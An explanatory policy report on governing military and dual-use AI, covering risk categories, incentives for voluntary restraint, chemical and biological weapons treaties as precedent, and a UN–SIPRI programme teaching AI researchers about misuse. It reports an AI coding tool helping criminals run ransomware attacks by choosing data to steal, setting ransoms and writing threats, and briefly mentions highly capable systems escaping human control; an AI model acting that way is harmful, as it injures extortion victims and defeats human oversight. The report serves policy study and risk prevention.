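# Working with Universities and AI Companies to Govern Military AI Risks

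## Why governing military AI depends on researchers and companies

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces develop, buy or use, whether in weapons or in support tasks such as intelligence analysis, planning and logistics. Governments have mostly been responsible for governing it. Diplomats negotiate treaties, ministries write doctrine and military lawyers review new weapons. But much of the underlying technology comes from university laboratories, which publish the methods, and private companies, which train the models and sell them largely to civilians. Civilian AI is AI that people research, build or sell for non-military purposes, however it is later used.

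Researchers and companies therefore make decisions that matter for international security well before any government becomes involved, including what to test, what to publish, whom to sell to and on what terms. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), Unal and Richard (2024) argue that responsibility for precautions cannot rest with states alone, and that companies, academics, designers and standards bodies share it throughout the life of an AI system.

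Technology of this sort is usually called dual-use, a term with more than one meaning. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful uses. Export control officials now apply it to anything with both civilian and military uses. Writers on technology and society also include any well-meant invention that someone can use for harm, including cybercrime and political manipulation. The broad sense suits AI best, because one language model can draft a business letter, a fraudulent email and an intelligence summary.

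### How civilian AI reaches armed forces and attackers

Militaries get AI from companies most directly by buying it. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that until 2026 the US Department of Defense used models from Anthropic, which also sells models to the public, for classified work. The software company Palantir also used Anthropic's models in its work on Maven, a military targeting system.

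Combatants can adapt civilian technology for military use without the maker's agreement. Commercial drones for farming and photography increasingly carry software that lets them navigate on their own and track people or objects. DJI, the market leader, has said it unequivocally opposes weaponising its products, but combatants in Ukraine have used its drones on a massive scale.

A developer can also release AI openly, for instance as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Boulanin and colleagues imagine a researcher who writes a new algorithm for controlling a drone swarm and posts it on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, where armies and armed groups can download it as easily as students can.

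Published research alone can create a weapons risk. In 2022, a group of scientists took a machine-learning model that predicts whether a candidate drug will be toxic and adapted it to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The model generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours, according to an essay by the UNODA official Charles Ovink for the Indian think tank ORF. The scientists publicised the experiment as a warning. Somebody would still have to make and deliver a substance to use it as a weapon, but the hard-won knowledge in the model came from ordinary drug discovery.

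How much control the maker keeps depends on how the technology reaches its users. A company that sells access to a model can write limits into the contract, watch for abuse and cut the customer off. A drone manufacturer can program no-fly zones or withhold software updates, though it may never deal with the person flying the drone. Nobody can recall code or model weights once they are public, and a scientist can control a risky result only before publishing it.

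Boulanin and colleagues argue that AI differs in three ways from the many older technologies that have been misused, such as the Toyota pick-up trucks favoured by the terrorist organisation ISIS around 2015, which led few people to conclude that car makers needed a special place in arms control. AI lets people without technical skill or large resources carry out sophisticated attacks, lets them operate at much greater scale, and may open up new ways of doing harm, as the toxic molecules suggest. Ovink adds that controls on AI are hard to enforce because algorithms and data are intangible and change quickly, companies guard them as trade secrets, and the equipment and expertise for repurposing them exist all over the world. There is often no checkpoint where a file can be stopped as customs officers can stop a truck, so the people who create it are more important to any system of control.

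### Misuse, accidents and structural change

Writers on AI risk commonly sort harms by cause. One category is misuse risk, the possibility that someone deliberately uses a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find harmful. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used its coding tool to plan and carry out parts of ransomware attacks, in which the attacker steals or locks data and demands payment. The tool selected which data to steal, set the ransom and wrote the threats. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election campaign, a fake audio recording seemed to capture the pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud. The candidate lost, but researchers still dispute whether the recording changed the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved in making it.

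Under this definition, misuse depends on what the maker intended. An army that straps explosives to a DJI drone is misusing it, but an army that uses a targeting system bought from a willing supplier is not, even if the targeting system does far more damage. Governing military AI therefore has to cover the terms on which willing suppliers sell, as well as preventing misuse.

Accidental risk arises when the intended use of a system has unintended harmful effects. The system may fail, or it may work as designed and still do damage, as social media recommendation software did when it gave people what they liked and deepened political division. The link to international security is often indirect. For example, if chatbot errors accumulate online and reduce trust in official information, a government facing a large cyberattack may find it harder to calm public demands for retaliation against a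 suspected state. Boulanin and colleagues also include in this category the possibility that highly capable systems escape human control, which some prominent researchers take very seriously and others reject.

Structural risk comes from the way AI as a whole reshapes economies, societies and the balance of power between states. The debate over open release shows how hard this risk is to avoid. Publishing the best models gives military programmes and malicious groups everywhere more capability, but withholding them may lead states that feel left behind to respond with trade measures or destabilising weapons programmes. Something similar has already happened with hardware. After the United States restricted China's access to certain AI chips, China's response included a UN resolution criticising such controls.

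Boulanin and colleagues recommend responsible innovation for all of these risks, which means identifying, assessing and reducing possible harms during research and product development. They say it could prevent or mitigate most of the risks. This claim is most convincing for misuse, where a company can test for a dangerous ability and block it. It is weaker for structural risk, because testing by one laboratory, however careful, does not change how the US and Chinese governments see each other's progress.

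A small survey by the same researchers provides some evidence on which misuse worries specialists most. They invited experts from government, academia, civil society and industry to rate their concern about three uses of AI from 0 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

| Use of AI to support or carry out | Rated 0–2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political surveillance, deception or persuasion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
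| Cyberattacks | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Physical attacks | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 14 |

Fourteen of 15 experts gave political misuse the top rating, and 9 of 15 gave cyberattack the same rating. Only 1 of 14 gave physical attack the top rating, but nine gave it the second-highest. Nine of 14 experts thought generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, had introduced new digital threats. Eight of 15 thought it had introduced new political threats, and 3 of 11 thought it had introduced new physical threats.

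The organisers picked the fifteen participants, who cannot represent the field, and the number who answered varied from question to question. The political question combined surveillance, deception and persuasion, so it gave respondents more to worry about than the other two did. The ratings measure concern, which mixes likelihood with severity. Boulanin and colleagues also noticed a familiarity bias. AI experts tended to stress what was new, while specialists in a given threat compared AI with earlier technologies and found the change smaller. In the wider debate over biological weapons, for example, AI researchers worry that models spread dangerous knowledge, and biosecurity experts reply that an attacker also needs intent, money and practical capability. The survey is reasonable evidence that informed people across several professions took misuse seriously, but poor evidence for ranking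 the threats when money is short.

### The bodies involved and the tools they have

Several organisations recur in this field. The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, discusses disarmament in its First Committee. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), part of the UN secretariat, supports states' disarmament talks. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous research body within the UN. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute, has worked with UNODA since 2023 to teach AI researchers about misuse. A group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on particular kinds of arms.

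The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are less formal. They took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, and bring together governments, industry, academics and civil society, as GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) describes. States are still in charge of the process, which REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) calls "State-led" as well as multistakeholder.

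Only a government, or the European Union (EU) within the powers its members have given it, can order a company to do something. The other bodies must work through four tools that are easy to confuse.

A norm is a shared expectation of behaviour, whether or not any law backs it. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants at a UN meeting on military AI in June 2026 stressed that humans must make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Such a norm works through reputation, so a state or company that ignores it risks little more than censure. A code of conduct puts expected practices in writing, usually for voluntary adoption. The Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies issued one in 2023 for developers of advanced AI. Its eleven recommendations include finding and reducing risks before release and dealing with patterns of misuse afterwards.

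Incentives make good conduct more worthwhile for a person or company. Unal and Richard suggest that states contractually require suppliers to review the legality of their products, in addition to the reviews of new weapons that states must conduct under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. For academics, the incentive might be promotion. Binding law imposes duties that courts or regulators can enforce, as the EU AI Act does for many civilian systems.

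In practice, voluntary codes and binding rules overlap. Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. A defence ministry could also write a voluntary code into a contract, which would require the supplier to follow it.

### Separate rules for civilian and military AI

States have so far written rules for military AI that leave out civilian AI, although the technology constantly moves between the two. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* notes that the General Assembly began to consider military AI only in 2024, after smaller groups of states had discussed it outside the UN. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), applies to the whole life of a military system, from before design to decommissioning,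 but states that it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to invite the views of industry and scientists, so companies could comment on military AI, but states were not discussing the companies' civilian development work. Boulanin and colleagues find that the CCW and REAIM talks also concentrate on military development.

The civilian instruments, by contrast, leave out military AI. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, sets out states' commitments on digital technology "in the non-military domain". A year later, states created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and an annual global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025)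 limits both to "the non-military domain".

The EU AI Act has a comparable exclusion. Under *Article 2*, it does not apply to systems in so far as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Legislators justified this in *Recital 24* by pointing to the EU treaties, which leave national security to member states, and to the particular character of defence policy. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells a product to both hospitals and armies must still comply with the Act for its hospital customers. Other cases are less clear, and a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog warns that national security, which is outside the Act, is hard to distinguish from public security in practice.

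A general-purpose model can be developed in a civilian laboratory and later used in a military command post. Civilian rules may govern its development and public sale, while military talks concern its use by armed forces. Neither fully covers the handover, when a company decides whether to supply an army and what to disclose about the model's weaknesses. Constantin identifies one consequence for Europe: a laboratory that refuses a military use can rely only on its contract, because the Act gives regulators no role in the dispute.

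The G7 code and the EU's rules for general-purpose models partly fill this gap by addressing misuse, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and meetings under the chemical and biological weapons treaties have begun to discuss AI with industry. But no forum can look at the civilian and military sides together. Boulanin and colleagues hope that the scientific panel will keep international peace and security as a standing item on its agenda. The panel could plausibly study criminals' misuse of civilian models, but its mandate excludes an army's use of the same models. Responsibility is also split within national governments, where economy ministries promote responsible AI while interior, foreign and defence ministries each deal with some of the dangers.

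States show little sign of extending AI governance to military uses. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the EU. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) and the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) both report that the draft covered only non-military uses. They differ on the number of abstentions, giving 47 and 42 respectively.

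### Why companies struggle to hold back alone

Because law is absent or partial, governing military AI depends a good deal on voluntary restraint, which can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Boulanin and colleagues describe responsible innovation as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all took care, but each can gain by leaving it to others. Researchers at OpenAI made a similar argument in 2019, warning that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety.

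An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Two companies, Alpha and Beta, each have a new model ready. Each can test its model for misuse and wait until the safeguards work, or release it at once. The market is worth 12. The companies split it evenly if they make the same choice, but if only one releases at once, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Testing costs 1. Every untested release also costs each company 2, because incidents damage trust in the whole industry. Each cell gives Alpha's result, then Beta's.

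| | Beta tests | Beta releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha tests** | 5, 5 | −1, 8 |
| **Alpha releases at once** | 8, −1 | 2, 2 |

If Beta tests, Alpha earns 5 by testing too and 8 by releasing at once. If Beta releases at once, Alpha loses 1 by testing and earns 2 by releasing at once. Releasing at once is better for Alpha by 3 in both cases, and the same is true for Beta, so both release at once and earn 2 each when they could have earned 5 each by testing. A promise to test changes none of these payoffs. The table also leaves out harm to the victims of an attack, which neither company counts.

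Companies compete repeatedly, so voluntary restraint has a better chance than a single round suggests. If Alpha and Beta face the same choice every year, and each will stop testing for good once the other does, then releasing early gains 3 now and loses 3 in every later year. Restraint can hold if each company values next year's earnings at least half as much as this year's. But each has to be able to see what the other is doing, and Boulanin and colleagues found that some companies are more open about their methods than others. The record is mixed. They list twelve companies that had published frameworks for managing the dangers of their most capable models, so some restraint does occur without compulsion. They also cite reports that Google and Anthropic sped up product releases after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

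A binding minimum standard removes the option of releasing without tests. If it covers both companies, each earns 5 and neither loses customers by being careful. If it covers only Alpha, Alpha earns −1 while Beta earns 8. Large AI companies raise a similar objection when they warn that heavy regulation would favour competitors in less regulated countries. Boulanin and colleagues see the same problem as a reason for governments to coordinate internationally. A standard also needs tests that work, and the EU reportedly left its code of practice voluntary partly because such tests were immature.

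A penalty still lets a company release a system without testing it, but makes doing so less profitable. If Alpha is certain to be fined 4 for each untested release, it earns 4 from releasing early when Beta tests and −2 when Beta does not. Testing earns Alpha 5 and −1, so it is better off testing in both cases. Without a fine, releasing early earns Alpha 3 more than testing, so the expected fine must exceed 3. If regulators catch one offender in four, the fine itself must exceed 12.

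A large customer can get the same result without legislation. Suppose a ministry offers a contract worth 4 to every company that can show it has tested its model. If Beta tests, Alpha now gets 9 by testing and 8 by not testing. If Beta doesn't test, Alpha gets 3 by testing and 2 by not testing. Alpha is therefore better off testing in both cases. The ministry has to offer enough, though. If the two companies must share one contract worth 4, each gets a total of 7 when both test, which is less than the 8 either could get by not testing while the other does.

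Buyers can also discourage restraint. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that the department needed software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". Anthropic had insisted on limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and Constantin reports that the department had by then moved about 90% of its classified AI workload away from the company. In the example, a contract worth 4 that goes only to companies without such limits would raise the reward for abandoning restraint from 3 to 7.

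## The precedent of chemical and biological weapons control

Chemical companies once faced much the same problem as Alpha and Beta. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into pesticides, plastics and inks, and a company that turned away a suspicious buyer could lose the sale to a less careful competitor. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, dealt with this by putting the chemical industries of all its member states under the same rules. It bans chemical weapons and opens civilian chemical plants to international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

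### How the chemical industry came to accept inspections

Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, arms control treaties had rarely affected private companies. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, lists inspections at missile factories as one of the few exceptions.

According to *The Australia Group at 40*, an Australian commentary published by Pearls and Irritations, talks on a chemical weapons ban stalled in the 1980s over two technical problems. Negotiators could not work out how to separate the chemicals that mattered for weapons from those in legitimate industrial use, and they lacked a practical way to verify and enforce a ban. The major producers were also divided over inspections, which would intrude on private industry to an unprecedented degree. Trade secrets were a concern because an inspector who can tell whether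 a plant is making nerve agent may also learn how it makes its legal products. The final treaty includes an annex on protecting confidential information.

In September 1989 Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, chaired a conference of governments and chemical companies in Canberra to break the impasse. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers pledged to support a ban. Tom Reynolds, who led Australia's industry delegation, said the global industry had never before made a statement on anything. The parties included Iran and Iraq, both accused of using chemical weapons in their recent war, and European industries with links to Libya's weapons programme. Because participation was so broad, fewer competitors remained to take the suspicious orders that a company refused. The Indian defence think tank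 IDSA (2012) judges that support from industry and civil society was critical to many countries' decisions to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Companies also gained from the treaty. Private sales had helped chemical weapons spread during the 1980s, and a ban let reputable producers distance themselves from that trade. The treaty restricts trade in the most sensitive chemicals with countries that stay outside it, so companies in countries that refused to join risked losing foreign customers. The main American chemical trade association made this argument when it urged the US Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997.

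### What the treaty requires of chemical plants

The CWC defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts if someone makes, keeps or uses it to kill or harm people through its toxicity, whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists. In February 2026 five European governments announced their conclusion that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Epibatidine is on none of the lists, and chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. The OPCW's Director-General responded that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm is a chemical weapon under the treaty, whatever its origin.

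Governments and inspectors use the lists to decide where to look. The lists are divided into three parts, called schedules. The rules also cover a fourth group of plants because of the quantity and type of chemicals they produce. The inspection figures below come from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of plant | Chemicals involved | Inspections in 2025 |
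|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and close relatives with little or no peaceful use | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Weapons ingredients and toxic chemicals that industry makes in modest amounts | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Weapons ingredients and toxic chemicals that industry makes in large amounts | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Over 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or over 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 130 |

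Almost two-thirds of the 200 inspections therefore took place at plants in the last row. Inspectors visit them because equipment that makes large amounts of an ordinary chemical might also be able to make a weapon.

The treaty applies to companies through national law, so a company that conceals what it makes is breaking its own country's law. Chemical companies report their production to a national authority, which passes the information to the OPCW, whose inspectors then visit a selection of plants to check it. In Britain, the authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains that the government must report to Parliament every year on declarations, inspections and licences.

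Inspection on this scale is expensive, and the OPCW now plans fewer inspections than it once did. It used to plan 241 industry inspections a year but cut the number during the pandemic, and it does not intend to return to 241 until 2027. It plans 210 for 2026, but the Director-General warned in March that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent inspectors from completing them.

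Routine inspections also depend on honest declarations by governments. Since 2014 the OPCW has identified 26 problems with Syria's account of its former chemical weapons programme, and by March 2026 it had resolved only seven. In January 2026 a team visited a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the base a month earlier and had reportedly gone to a scrapyard for destruction.

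### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), agreed in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW. In the 1990s, governments began negotiating a binding protocol to strengthen it. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing among other things that inspections would put companies' confidential information at risk. Chemical companies had accepted inspections despite a similar worry, but biology is also harder to inspect. A laboratory can grow a dangerous organism from a tiny sample, so a rule based on tonnage would miss most of the risk.

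Richard Guthrie, who has followed the treaty's meetings for many years, nonetheless credits it with a major part in preventing biological weapons from becoming widespread, in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Its members are trying again to strengthen it. By late August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of a draft report, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Their last session opens on 7 December 2026 and lasts five days. The report would set up bodies for scientific advice and international assistance and lay out topics for further talks on verification, but it would not create an inspectorate. Any country can block the report because the group works by consensus.

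The BWC has no inspectors, so it relies on national laws and on scientists' willingness to police their own work. The OPCW has inspectors, but they cannot watch every laboratory, so it has also promoted codes of conduct.

### What the Hague and Tianjin guidelines ask of scientists

The Hague Ethical Guidelines began as a German initiative. The OPCW hosted two workshops on them in 2015, and Alejandra Suárez, chair of its Scientific Advisory Board, convened the first. The drafters built on codes chemists had already written, and OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines 2nd Workshop Report* mentions a presentation on 142 of them. Accounts of who took part differ. OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* refers to experts from 24 countries, while the statement on the guidelines from the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), the industry's global body, counts 39 scientists and chemistry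 professionals from 29 countries.

The guidelines' core principle is that people should use achievements in chemistry to benefit humankind and protect the environment. Under the guidelines, teachers, chemists and policymakers should know that some chemicals can be used as weapons or to make them, and should work to prevent misuse. Chemists should also protect materials and equipment from theft, report misuse to the authorities, and make sure that the people they supervise do no harm. Professional societies can adapt the guidelines for their own codes, which need not mention chemical weapons at all. This flexibility makes the guidelines easy to adopt, but it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

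The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines took longer to develop and involved more diplomacy. China and Pakistan proposed a model code for biologists to the BWC's members in 2016, based on work at Tianjin University. From January 2021 the university revised it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. The partners worked closely with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*.

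The Tianjin text sets out ten principles for scientists and their institutions. Under these principles, scientists should follow the law and ethical standards, look for risks at every stage of a project, and weigh the possible harm before they publish results. Institutions should train their staff and set up procedures to manage risky work. The tenth principle, in the version the United Nations circulated, encourages scientists to share good security practices across borders and to offer help when a biological threat appears. Like the Hague guidelines, the Tianjin text is voluntary, and institutions can use it to write or improve their own codes.

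Scientific and industry bodies have endorsed both texts. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, a federation of academic and industrial chemists, endorsed the Hague guidelines in 2016, followed by the ICCA in 2018 and the International Chemical Trade Association in 2022, according to OPCW's *International Chemical Trade Association Endorses Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2022). The Hague guidelines also informed the Global Chemists' Code of Ethics. The IAP endorsed the Tianjin guidelines in 2021. These endorsements do not show how many chemists or biologists have read the guidelines, or whether anyone has dropped a project or reported a colleague because of them.

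Governments have been more cautious. In December 2015, CWC member states did no more than acknowledge the Hague guidelines. In 2022, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Biological Weapons Convention Should Endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* called on BWC members to endorse the Tianjin text, but at their August 2026 session they were still arguing over which verb to use. China pointed out that an earlier draft had used "endorse" and said it could accept nothing stronger than "acknowledge". Iran preferred "take note". The United States, whose State Department had been in close contact with the drafters, proposed deleting the sentence.

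### The experiment with toxic molecules

The 2022 experiment in which a drug-discovery model proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules began with a conference invitation. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, regularly holds a conference on new science that might affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties. It asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's scientists later admitted that they had never considered this. They worked on computers and had assumed that security concerns were for people who handled pathogens or dangerous chemicals.

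Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* that once the scientists had set the company's model to seek toxicity, its suggestions included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

The scientists withheld the operational details when they published. They did not make or test any of the molecules, so the experiment established less than some retellings suggest. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of AI in cancer research, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but not that any particular molecule was as toxic as predicted. Still, the model had a legitimate purpose and had attracted no official concern, and its makers found the danger only because a government laboratory asked them to look.

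Urbina and colleagues recommended that companies using AI to discover drugs agree on a code of conduct, inspired by the Hague guidelines, and that they train staff and secure their technology. One of several options for withholding risky research was to offer a model through a controlled online service and release the code and data only on request. The scientists also wanted a hotline to the authorities for reporting work on toxic molecules without a medical purpose, and more ethics training at universities, especially for computing students. They noted that hundreds of companies used AI in similar ways, so controlled access at one of them would do little by itself.

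### What the treaty bodies have done about AI

The OPCW has gone further than the BWC's members in bringing industry into its work on AI. In January 2025 it set up a temporary group of 15 experts from its Scientific Advisory Board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. The group met in The Hague and Shanghai, heard 26 presentations and produced 16 recommendations, published in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As of March 2026, the advisory board still had to formally adopt the recommendations and the Director-General still had to endorse them.

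Four of the recommendations concern people who build AI or automated laboratories. The first is for the OPCW to keep in regular contact with leading academic and industrial developers of automated laboratories. The second is to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning how to make chemicals, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without proving who they are, and to try to make these companies aware of the risks. The third is to build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals. The fourth is to draw up a list of signs of possible misuse that national authorities could recognise, such as unusual patterns of questions to a chemistry tool.

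The group also discussed steps a responsible supplier might take, such as checking a customer's identity and purpose before giving access to advanced features, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. These measures are sensible, and some AI companies already run tests for weapons-related knowledge. But the OPCW has no power to require any of them, and the recommendation is only that it "should attempt to raise awareness" among vendors. Half of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI for tasks such as processing declarations and training inspectors.

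The OPCW's workshops have reached industry unevenly. ThreatBeat's *Strengthening chemical security* reports that experts and companies met in Nairobi in February 2025 to develop guidelines that would help sellers of hazardous chemicals know their customers. AI suppliers could adopt a similar practice. In April 2026, the OPCW's annual workshop in Seoul focused on AI for the first time, with speakers from industry and universities. It drew 21 participants from 18 countries, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026). But the OPCW's *Invitation to Apply for the Seoul Workshop* (2026) had gone to government representatives, so the event mainly taught officials about AI. The OPCW has also held a panel with people from Google DeepMind, IBM and Chemical.AI, which gave it direct contact with the developers it wants to influence.

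Work on AI under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is at an earlier stage because the treaty still has no permanent scientific advisory body. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) tried out such a body in February 2024, when 38 experts from 32 countries spent two days discussing AI and biological security. The IAP's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism* (2024) records their call for continuous monitoring of AI.

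In August 2026 UNIDIR and the BWC's small support unit held two discussions alongside the treaty negotiations. Speakers at one of them presented practical tools (UNIDIR, 2026). The research organisation RAND grades AI tools for biology by risk, so that governments can focus on the most dangerous without restricting all of them. Another organisation, IBBIS, offers free software that companies making DNA to order can use to check whether a customer has requested a dangerous sequence. Companies can start using it at once, without waiting for diplomats to agree on a treaty text.

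### How far the chemical precedent applies to AI

A chemical inspector can compare a company's declaration with its tanks, pipes and delivery records. If a plant has declared 300 tonnes and has the equipment for 3,000, the inspector can ask why. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that someone can copy in minutes, so an inspector who finds one copy learns nothing about how many others exist or who has them. In this respect AI is closer to biology, where a small sample can multiply and where governments have failed for decades to agree on inspections.

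AI also has no counterpart to the chemical schedules, and states have not agreed on which models or abilities to prohibit. A molecule has a fixed structure, so laboratories in different countries can agree on whether it is on the list. Developers constantly retrain and modify AI models, and one model can have thousands of harmless uses and a few dangerous ones. Its dangerous abilities may become apparent only through testing, as they did for Urbina and colleagues.

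The lack of a list is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The CWC's basic ban depends on what a chemical is meant for, and most of the treaty's industry inspections take place at plants covered by its rules for unlisted chemicals. States could similarly prohibit the use of any AI to develop a chemical weapon without first deciding which models are dangerous. The CWC arguably does this already, since it forbids members to develop such weapons by any means.

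They could also use size to decide which developers deserve more attention. The EU AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model needs extra safeguards if its training used more than a set amount of computing. This measure works better for finding large developers than for finding danger. A small specialised model like the one in the toxic molecule experiment would fall far below the threshold, and someone can copy a large model without training it further.

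AI is also weakening chemical controls. The OPCW's experts warn that a customer could use one online service to design a molecule and another to have a remote, automated laboratory make it, without buying the ingredients or touching any equipment. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases would see only part of what was happening. Much of the evidence would be in the service providers' records of who logged in, what they asked for and which experiments they ordered. Routine CWC inspections cover chemical plants and give the OPCW no general right to see a software company's logs, so it needs the cooperation of these companies, which it has only begun to contact.

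Codes of conduct transfer to AI more easily than inspections do, because they do not need a list or a threshold. Their value depends on whether they reach people who do not think of their work as a security matter. The OPCW's experts cite research finding that codes work best when scientists, officials and security specialists keep talking and working together. For example, the Hague guidelines had existed for six years, but the company's scientists thought about misuse only when a government laboratory asked them about it directly in the Spiez invitation.

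Demand for the product may matter more than any technical difference. By 1989 most chemical companies had little to lose from a ban on chemical weapons, because they earned their money elsewhere and wanted no association with poison gas. Armed forces, however, want AI and pay well for it. No treaty bans military AI as a whole, so an AI company that refuses a defence ministry cannot point to a rule that also binds its competitors. The chemical precedent is therefore most useful for stopping people from using civilian AI to make weapons that governments have already outlawed, and much less useful to a company deciding whether to sell a targeting system to its own government.

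## The UN and SIPRI programme to teach AI researchers about misuse

The toxic molecule experiment came about because the researchers were invited to speak about how someone might misuse their work. Few AI researchers get such an invitation. From 2023 to 2025, in a project funded by the European Union, UNODA and SIPRI asked students, professors and companies working on civilian AI how their work might be misused.

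SIPRI researchers Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards had already studied the subject in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security*, published in November 2020. It is the first item on the reading list in UNODA's *Responsible AI and peace and security*. According to UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, earlier work by the two organisations had found that people in civilian AI were too often unaware of the risks of misuse and unsure what they could do about them. In November 2022 the Council of the European Union agreed to fund a three-year project under the EU's common foreign and security policy.

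Charles Ovink, who led the work for UNODA, explained the reasoning in the Observer Research Foundation's *AI risks for international peace and security*. Life scientists and arms control experts had long talked to each other, so biologists generally knew that others might misuse peaceful research. AI had no such history, and its researchers often hesitated to join arms control discussions. Ovink wanted to reach companies, educators and students. Companies could add security risks to their existing checks, and educators could put the subject into formal training. Students might then treat it as an ordinary part of the job.

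### Who took part

Boulanin and colleagues count 24 events between 2022 and 2025.

| Type of event | Number | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Thematic dialogues | 7 | People from several sectors |
| Public panel discussions | 2 | Experts and a general audience |
| Closed-door roundtables | 6 | Companies |
| In-person workshops | 5 | Graduate students in AI and related fields |
| Faculty roundtables | 4 | Professors and other teaching staff |

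More than 200 experts from universities, industry, governments and international organisations shared their views during the project. A six-member advisory board could guide the project but not make decisions. None of its members worked for a company that trains large AI models. Five were professors, mostly of robotics or computer science, and the sixth worked for a consulting firm.

The student workshops were small. UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) describes two of them in detail. In February 2024, 18 students from 13 countries attended a two-day workshop in Tallinn, and in June another 18, from 11 countries, met in Lisbon. Both groups included Chinese students, and the Tallinn group also had participants from Iran and India. If the other three workshops were about the same size, the project trained roughly 90 students in person.

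The students attended seminars on misuse and AI governance, answered live polls and did their own risk assessments. They also did red-team and blue-team exercises, in which one side typically looks for ways to attack or misuse a system and the other tries to stop it. For the November 2024 workshop in Brussels, the organisers paid for travel and accommodation, required no knowledge of ethics or security, and promised a United Nations certificate to everyone who finished. They selected applicants for their motivation and for diversity of country, gender, discipline and career plans. The call for applications listed universities in every inhabited region except North America, where the largest AI companies are based.

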